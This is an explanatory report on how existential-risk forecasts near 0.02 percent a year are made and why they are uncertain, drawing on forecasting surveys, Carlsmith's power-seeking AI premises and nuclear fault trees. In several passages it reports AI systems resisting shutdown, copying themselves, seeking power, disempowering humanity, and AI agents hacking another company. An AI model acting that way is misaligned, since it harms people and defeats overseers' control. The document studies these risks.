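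The yearly risk rises steeply after 2030 in every row. The superforecasters' estimate of yearly extinction risk keeps rising after 2050, to about 600 times its level before 2031, while the other three estimates fall somewhat. These rates are rough because the person who gave the median forecast for 2030 may not be the one who gave it for 2050.

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than a global catastrophe. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might kill people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources they need to survive, and that it might need to succeed only once.

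The superforecasters gave a 0.0043 percent chance that natural disasters other than disease would cause extinction by 2100. That is about 1 in 1.8 million a year, well within the limits implied by humanity's long survival. But their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.47 percent, less than half the 1 percent they gave for all causes. They may have left room for dangers that nobody had named, or not checked the sum.

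### The expert panel in 2026

Participants in the tournament submitted their last forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey, is more recent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

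| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, cumulative risk | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Slow progress, yearly risk since the previous date | 0.018 percent | 0.046 percent | 0.020 percent |
| Rapid progress, cumulative risk | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Rapid progress, yearly risk since the previous date | 0.22 percent | 0.21 percent | 0.11 percent |

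With slow progress, the yearly risk of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity is close to 0.02 percent both before 2031 and after 2050. In the tournament, the median forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2100 were four to six times those for AI extinction. If the same ratio applied here, the yearly risk of extinction would be roughly 0.003 to 0.005 percent.

The death of a tenth of humanity is a very high threshold for a catastrophe. In the MIT and Queensland survey, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as catastrophic, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The panel of experts and superforecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Some panelists expected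 such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10 percent of the population.

Progress up to October 2026 looks more like the rapid scenario, at least for work done on computers. The L.A. Times reports that AI systems are answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. That goes well beyond what a capable assistant does. There is less evidence that AI matches the best humans at physical tasks, and the optimists quoted in the article think AI will still need people to build and control things in the physical world.

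Someone who gave the two scenarios equal odds would put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.54 percent, or 0.12 percent a year. Even a one in ten chance of the rapid scenario would put the annual risk at about 0.04 percent, twice the 0.02 percent estimate. This calculation is only illustrative, since it ignores everything between the two scenarios.

### How the wording changes the answer

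The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament. When it asked them for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, it showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million.

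The first answer equals 0.065 percent a year and the second less than one in a billion a year. This 750,000-fold difference is very unlikely to reflect a real change of opinion between the surveys. A likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. A request for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, whereas several of the example probabilities were tiny. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

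A Forecasting Research Institute staff member wrote in the comments under the institute's announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. Even a hundredfold shift could turn 0.02 percent into 2 percent or 0.0002 percent.

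Wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel which scenario of AI progress the panelists would later judge to have come true. The institute first reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities of each scenario. Comments under its introduction to the panel show that it corrected the report after readers objected.

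### Median or mean

Suppose that five forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.02, 0.1 and 1 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 0.02 percent. The mean is 0.22 percent, eleven times the median, and almost nine tenths of it comes from the most worried forecaster. If that person changed 1 percent to 5 percent, the mean would rise to about 1 percent and the median would not change.

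The choice between the mean and the median depends on what the extreme answers represent. If each of the five answers is equally likely to be right, the mean is the right probability to act on, because a one in five chance that the risk is 1 percent contributes 0.2 percent by itself. If extreme answers are mostly mistakes, the median is safer. The difference is nearly as large in the tournament's data. Among all participants who gave an answer above zero, the median risk of extinction from AI was equivalent to about 0.013 percent a year and the mean to 0.12 percent.

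Asking more people may not solve the problem. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to be very fat-tailed, so enormous errors are fairly common. In Cooke's simulations, averages of such numbers may never stabilize, because one new answer can outweigh all the earlier ones.

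### Who takes part

The median is also sensitive to who answers. If the two least worried of the five forecasters dropped out, the median would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 percent. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that 51 percent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments about extinction. Nobody has tested this, but about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The AI experts' median estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 comes from only 29 people.

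The later panel is larger and more mixed. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), its 277 expert respondents included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. This is not obviously a fault, because whether AI could kill everyone depends on both how AI works and how governments and armies would respond, and no profession has expertise in all of these areas.

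### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three on tests of AI in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

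Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts did worse. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

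The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose view of the distant future to trust. But it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy so far and how worried they were about extinction.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores did give lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. But five experts are a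 tiny sample, and people who are good at guessing what others think may not be right about AI.

Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may not underestimate the danger by as much. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, which is still only 0.013 percent a year. The AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement was about how dangerous such AI would be.

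### Why the disagreement persists

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why, a method called adversarial collaboration. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven who were concerned were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

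The Forecasting Research Institute found that, after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

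The final medians are equivalent to 0.0015 and 0.29 percent a year. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.021 percent, which is very close to 0.02 percent even though neither group's median is. Their ordinary mean is 0.14 percent.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. Concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years passed without such a finding. The institute expected the answer to one of the strongest questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

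The two groups mostly agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, such as those behind the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI.

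The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. At a constant rate, these are 0.036 and 0.051 percent a year. These rates differ by a factor of 1.4, whereas the estimates for this century differed by a factor of nearly 200. The gap is smaller partly because the thousand-year question covers more outcomes and partly because the sceptics spread the danger over many centuries.

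Many sceptics gave low forecasts but still considered their own numbers worryingly high. In the earlier tournament, the institute asked superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, and they gave AI the largest share.

### Estimates from people who build AI

Some of the highest estimates come from individual AI researchers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, far above any survey estimate for so short a period. The expert panel's medians imply that, if AI progress is rapid, the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity over the same decade is about 2 percent. That is about a fifth of Hubinger's figure, and for a much smaller catastrophe.

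In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. The L.A. Times quotes his claim that AI developers themselves sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He gave no probability there, and "could" is compatible with almost any number above zero.

Researchers at these companies see new systems before the public does, which is a reason to take them seriously. But nobody scores their forecasts, and those who speak out may be more worried than their colleagues. The newspaper mentions a suspicion that the large companies stress the danger because they want regulation that would keep out competitors, but that doesn't explain well why someone would resign and call his former employers reckless. A greater difficulty is that people with access to unreleased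 systems mainly learn how capable AI is becoming. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI and still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 1 in 800.

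## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Such an argument splits a catastrophe into a sequence of events, gives each event a probability and multiplies the probabilities. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this method can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a major nuclear war. Engineers use it for nuclear power and spaceflight, but Hellman warns that it is much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence.

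### Event trees and fault trees

If a catastrophe requires events A, B and C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier events have happened. The multiplication rule is exact, so any error must come from the numbers or the choice of steps.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever events could turn out differently. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end. A fault tree starts with the catastrophe and works backwards to its possible causes. Causes that must occur together are joined by an AND gate and their probabilities multiply, while causes that are each enough on their own are joined by an OR gate and their probabilities roughly add up, as long as they are small.

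Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance each year that an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory. An escaped pathogen has a 20 percent chance of spreading worldwide, a worldwide epidemic has a 20 percent chance of bringing down most governments, and civilisation then has a 10 percent chance of never recovering.

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002

The result is 0.02 percent a year. It is yearly because the first number is a yearly risk and the others are not measured over a period of time.

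Doubling all four numbers raises the result from 0.02 percent to 0.32 percent, and halving them lowers it to 0.00125 percent. Two people who differ by a factor of 4 on each step therefore differ by a factor of 256 on the result.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the four numbers is equally likely to be double or half its true value, the product will be within a factor of four of the truth in 14 cases out of 16. A sixteenfold error requires all four numbers to be wrong in the same direction, which is more likely when one optimist or pessimist chooses them all.

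### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this method to the danger that AI systems take power from humans by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

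| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
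| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 percent because developers might remove most tendencies to seek power, and testing should reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He gave the fifth 40 percent because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from a loss of control over everything, and governments and companies might respond in time.

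A 5 percent risk over the half-century to 2070 is about 0.1 percent a year, five times 0.02 percent. Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1 to 40 percent, or roughly 0.02 to 1 percent a year. Modest changes are enough to reach the low end. Reducing each of his six probabilities by a quarter lowers their product to 0.9 percent.

He called the estimate subjective and unstable, and said his central figure moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also had two more general doubts. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and forecasts of that kind are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

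Other readers thought 5 percent was too low. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, an online discussion of the report, objected that this figure implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. A reviewer also called the number much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, which is over 0.2 percent a year. His note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he reconsidered.

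The first premise now looks more likely than it did in 2021. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans will arrive between 2027 and 2047. Someone who accepts those dates could raise the probability of the first premise to nearly 100 percent. With the other five unchanged, the product would be about 7.9 percent, or about 0.19 percent a year from now until 2070.

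### A fault tree for nuclear war by mistake

Carlsmith had to judge every step himself, but for some dangers there are records of the early steps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches nuclear weapons in response.

In the American system, when one type of sensor detects a possible missile, officers hold a first conference. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who has between half an hour and almost no time to decide whether to launch.

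Each year from 1977 to 1983 had 43 to 255 first conferences and either none or two of the second kind. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm in either country that made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response. It happened in 1995, when Russia's warning system registered a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible submarine-launched missile.

The model combines these records with assumptions about crises, when officers need less evidence to conclude that an attack is under way. Its most likely value for the chance of a crisis is 2 percent a year, or one in fifty years, with a range from zero to 6 percent. It assumes a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear attack that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, with a probability taken from a survey of security experts.

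There is almost no evidence about whether a leader would launch. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. After a single alarm without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that its weakness may be most obvious in estimating the probability of a launch.

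They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the inputs. The preprint of June 2013 gives these results:

| Yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| Median | 0.9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02 to 7 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

The lower end of the main interval is 0.02 percent a year. The preprint also gives the mean as 0.02, but as a fraction, which equals 2 percent. A reader who confused the two would understate the model's mean by a factor of a hundred.

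All these figures are for a nuclear war, so an estimate of existential risk must also include the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If that chance were one in a hundred, the mean of 2 percent would become 0.02 percent a year. If it were one in ten, the result would be 0.2 percent. False alarm records can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

About half the mean risk comes from crises, although the assumptions imply that crises take up only about 0.16 percent of the time. Giving leaders more time to recognise a false alarm would reduce the risk most. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts to allow this, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, or to 0.5 percent if only one country did so. Keeping both countries' forces at a lower level of alert half the time would also reduce it to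 0.5 percent. However, Barrett and colleagues want further study of how these measures would affect the risk of intentional nuclear war before anyone recommends them.

The comparison between policies is more useful than the total, because some errors affect the estimated risk both before and after a change. If the model overstates a leader's willingness to launch, for example, it overstates both medians, but moving the submarines may still remove about two thirds of the risk. RAND, which drew fault trees for three pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict, reported that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

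### Uncertainty about every step

The mean in the nuclear model is more than twice the median. Such a gap is common when people multiply uncertain probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe has two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. Each step averages 50 percent, so the mean for the catastrophe is 25 percent. But the four possible combinations give 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median is 9 percent. One low probability makes the product low even when the other is high, because no probability can exceed 100 percent.

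Alex Bates applied this idea to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, similar to Carlsmith's, that lead to catastrophe once artificial general intelligence exists. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

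In about half of these simulations the risk was below 3 percent, and in about 5 percent it was 50 percent or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave a best estimate of 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the simulated risks, which is lower than their median.

The first conclusion follows if the survey answers are a good guide to the truth. But the chance that the catastrophe happens is the ordinary mean, not 1.6 percent, as with the five forecasters whose answers were equally likely to be right. That mean is 25 percent in the two-step example and around 15 percent in Bates's simulations. Bates accepts that people could argue over which average gives fair betting odds. None of these numbers converts into a yearly rate, because the survey question covered a catastrophe at any time after the invention.

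Random picking also assumes that the steps are unrelated, and Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" if they are not. Suppose that one unknown fact, such as how easily humans can control advanced AI, makes both steps in the example likely or both unlikely. Only the combinations with 81 and 1 percent remain, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent, even though the estimates for each step are the same as before. The simulations could understate both the mean risk and the chance of very high risk, because they combine one person's optimism about control with another's pessimism about deployment.

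### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that splitting an event into stages often makes it seem far less likely than it is, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his objections and replies to them.

One objection is that people do not change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate in 2016. Anyone who had seen Trump survive the first four would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, but it is hard to learn as much by imagining it.

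The pathogen example is open to the same mistake. Someone might estimate a 20 percent chance that governments collapse by thinking of an ordinary epidemic, but a pathogen that has already spread worldwide is probably worse. If the right conditional probability is 60 percent, the yearly risk is 0.06 percent instead of 0.02 percent.

Yudkowsky also argues that because people prefer middling probabilities, a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable. Twelve stages, each with a 50 percent chance, have a combined probability of 0.024 percent. An author who wanted a result near 0.02 percent could get one for almost any event by choosing how many stages to divide it into.

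Kaufman agrees that these errors happen but still thinks the method is useful, because it makes people consider each step. He points out that businesses regularly break down the path from visitor to customer this way, and says their estimates are much better than a single guess. The comparison is less helpful than it sounds, because a business can count how many visitors complete each step, while nobody can do that for the later steps of an existential catastrophe.

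In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that failing to split a claim into premises can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He considers this a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Bates's survey allows a better comparison, because respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the steps. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Splitting the scenario into steps lowered the estimate by only about a fifth to a quarter. Part of that gap may come from averaging each step across people before multiplying. Respondents may also have tried to keep their answers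 consistent, so the effect could be larger for people who never give a direct estimate.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake: a list of alternative routes can make an event seem too likely. Twenty independent routes with a 1 percent chance each give the event an 18 percent chance, but few people can tell whether a remote possibility deserves 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

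### Routes missing from the tree

A scenario tree gives the probability of reaching the catastrophe only by the routes drawn on it. If those routes add up to 0.02 percent a year and the missing routes together are just as likely, the total is about 0.04 percent. Estimating the existing branches more carefully would not reveal the missing routes.

Carlsmith treated his 5 percent as a lower bound because AI systems might seize power even if developers had no strong incentive to build them, or if the systems lacked some of the abilities he describes. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He did not try to include catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. Growiec and Prettner also concentrate on AI takeover, and say the total risk must be higher because accidents and deliberate misuse could also cause catastrophes.

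Barrett and colleagues think that some of their inputs are too high, including the chance of nuclear terrorism, but that the model may still understate the total because it omits many ways the system could fail. Engineers have the same difficulty with unforeseen failures in reactors and spacecraft. The model's data on false alarms were also about thirty years old in 2013.

Some catastrophes may not fit a sequence of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how small failures in a complex system can interact and worsen one another even when each part seems to work as intended. For example, a minor disruption in a tightly organised supply chain could spread until the whole system stops. Someone building a tree would have to think of such an interaction to include it.

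### Recent work on AI

Chin traces possible pathways from a hazard to serious harm for six dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sudden or gradual loss of control over AI. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin uses these pathways to find where people could intervene, and states that they are not meant to represent the risk quantitatively, so they don't give a yearly probability.

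Growiec and Prettner do use numbers, but mainly to calculate how much society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. That result reflects how much people stand to lose more than it supports a yearly risk of 0.02 percent.

To get a yearly figure from one of Chin's pathways, someone would need to estimate how often the first dangerous event happens each year and the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. Incident records could help with the first number, but estimates for the last steps, which no one has ever observed, would still depend on judgment.

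## Why very small probabilities are hard to justify

Curves fitted to past disasters, surveys of experts and multiplied scenario probabilities can all give a figure near 0.02 percent a year, but the reasoning behind each figure may contain a mistake. The chance of a mistake makes little difference to a moderately large probability, but it can be many times larger than a very small probability.

### Adding the chance of an error

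Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem with a basic rule of probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk assessment supplies only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the assessment is right (A). Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total probability is about a thousand times the report's own figure. Even if the report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, only P(X given A) becomes zero, and the one in a million chance remains.

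Suppose an argument gives a risk of 0.02 percent a year but has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 percent a year.

(0.0002 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.00019 + 0.0005 = 0.00069

The total is about 0.07 percent a year, more than three times the original figure, and 72 percent of it comes from the possibility of error. The table shows how the total changes under different values of both assumptions, and all its numbers are illustrative.

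| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if the risk is then zero | Total if it is then 0.1 percent | Total if it is then 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.020 percent | 0.021 percent | 0.030 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.019 percent | 0.024 percent | 0.069 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.016 percent | 0.036 percent | 0.216 percent |

The two chances of 1 in 1,000 multiply to one in a million, which is far larger than an estimate of one in a billion but would raise an estimate of 0.02 percent a year only to 0.0201 percent. The 0.02 percent estimate is still open to doubt, because arguments about AI or engineered pandemics probably have much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and some informed people think the risk is far above 0.02 percent.

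P(X given not A) is the risk a person would estimate without the argument, and people disagree about it. A value of 1 percent a year is about as high as Evan Hubinger's forecast for AI. With a 5 percent chance of error, the total is 0.034 percent using the concerned group's estimate of 0.29 percent from the adversarial collaboration, and 0.019 percent using the sceptics' estimate of 0.0015 percent.

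The correction for a possibly flawed argument suits calculated figures better than forecasts. A forecaster who has already allowed for being wrong about AI should not make the same allowance again. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can include an allowance for a mistake in one of its parts, but this can never fully cover the chance that the whole argument is flawed.

### How often careful work is wrong

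Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions for evidence on error rates. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that rate would miss many serious errors, because journals retract a paper only after somebody notices the problem.

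Simple slips are more common. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on getting the dose right. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

Most rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and error rates in medicine may not carry over to other fields. The evidence still makes it hard to claim that an argument has much less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, but it does not establish the 5 percent used above, which is a guess about a subject with no settled theory.

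An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of all three. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was more than a hundred times too low because nobody knew that radioactivity heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

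These chances of failure add up. Someone who is 98 percent sure of the theory, 97 percent sure of the model if the theory is right, and 99.9 percent sure of the arithmetic should be only 95 percent sure of the result.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One supposed danger was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated how often cosmic rays would produce strange matter in space. Stars would eventually absorb this matter, and if it were dangerous, astronomers would see more stars explode. The physicists used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the collider's risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

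The calculation takes about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the calculation as a whole would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is 1.5 million times the risk it was meant to establish.

After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored observation selection effects. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw, though Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow argument implies that it may not have been one. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

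The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In a 2008 safety study, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. The first was that several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. The third was that if the black holes were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

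Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of odds below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No one can be that sure of an argument, so almost all of anyone's uncertainty about the collider's safety must come from the chance that the physics or the reasoning is wrong.

To work out how safe the collider had to be, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. The probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to assume so low a value without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

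The example may be too severe, because much depends on what counts as a flaw. A mistake about neutron stars, for instance, would not affect the prediction that black holes evaporate. But the example shows that an extremely small probability in a safety report does little to reassure a careful reader, who needs to know how likely the report is to be wrong and what would follow if it were.

### What testing can show

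Engineers who write software for aircraft would like to prove by testing that it almost never fails. Butler and Finelli calculate how long this would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

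Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults appear less and less often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from earlier experiments on six programs and found that discovering the last fault that had to be removed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The one exception they allow is a system that needs to respond only once a day and that engineers can test in a fraction of a second, which could reach the same standard in under two years of testing.

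Butler and Finelli use the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. A risk of 0.02 percent a year is about one in 44 million per hour, which is in the range they consider impractical to demonstrate by testing. A software company can at least run thousands of copies of a program in separate trials, but because there is only one world, thousands of copies of an AI system acting in it at once are not separate trials of whether AI destroys it.

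*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar limit by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when a system has run for some time without failing. Under the paper's assumptions, the observer should give the system an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A risk of 0.02 percent a year gives an even chance of surviving about 3,470 years, so an observer relying on the record alone would need a failure-free record of that length to support the estimate.

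A short record can support a claim that a probability is very small only if the observer already had strong reasons to believe it. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants a million hours of reliable operation but can test for only a thousand. That person must be nearly convinced before the test begins, and the test adds little evidence.

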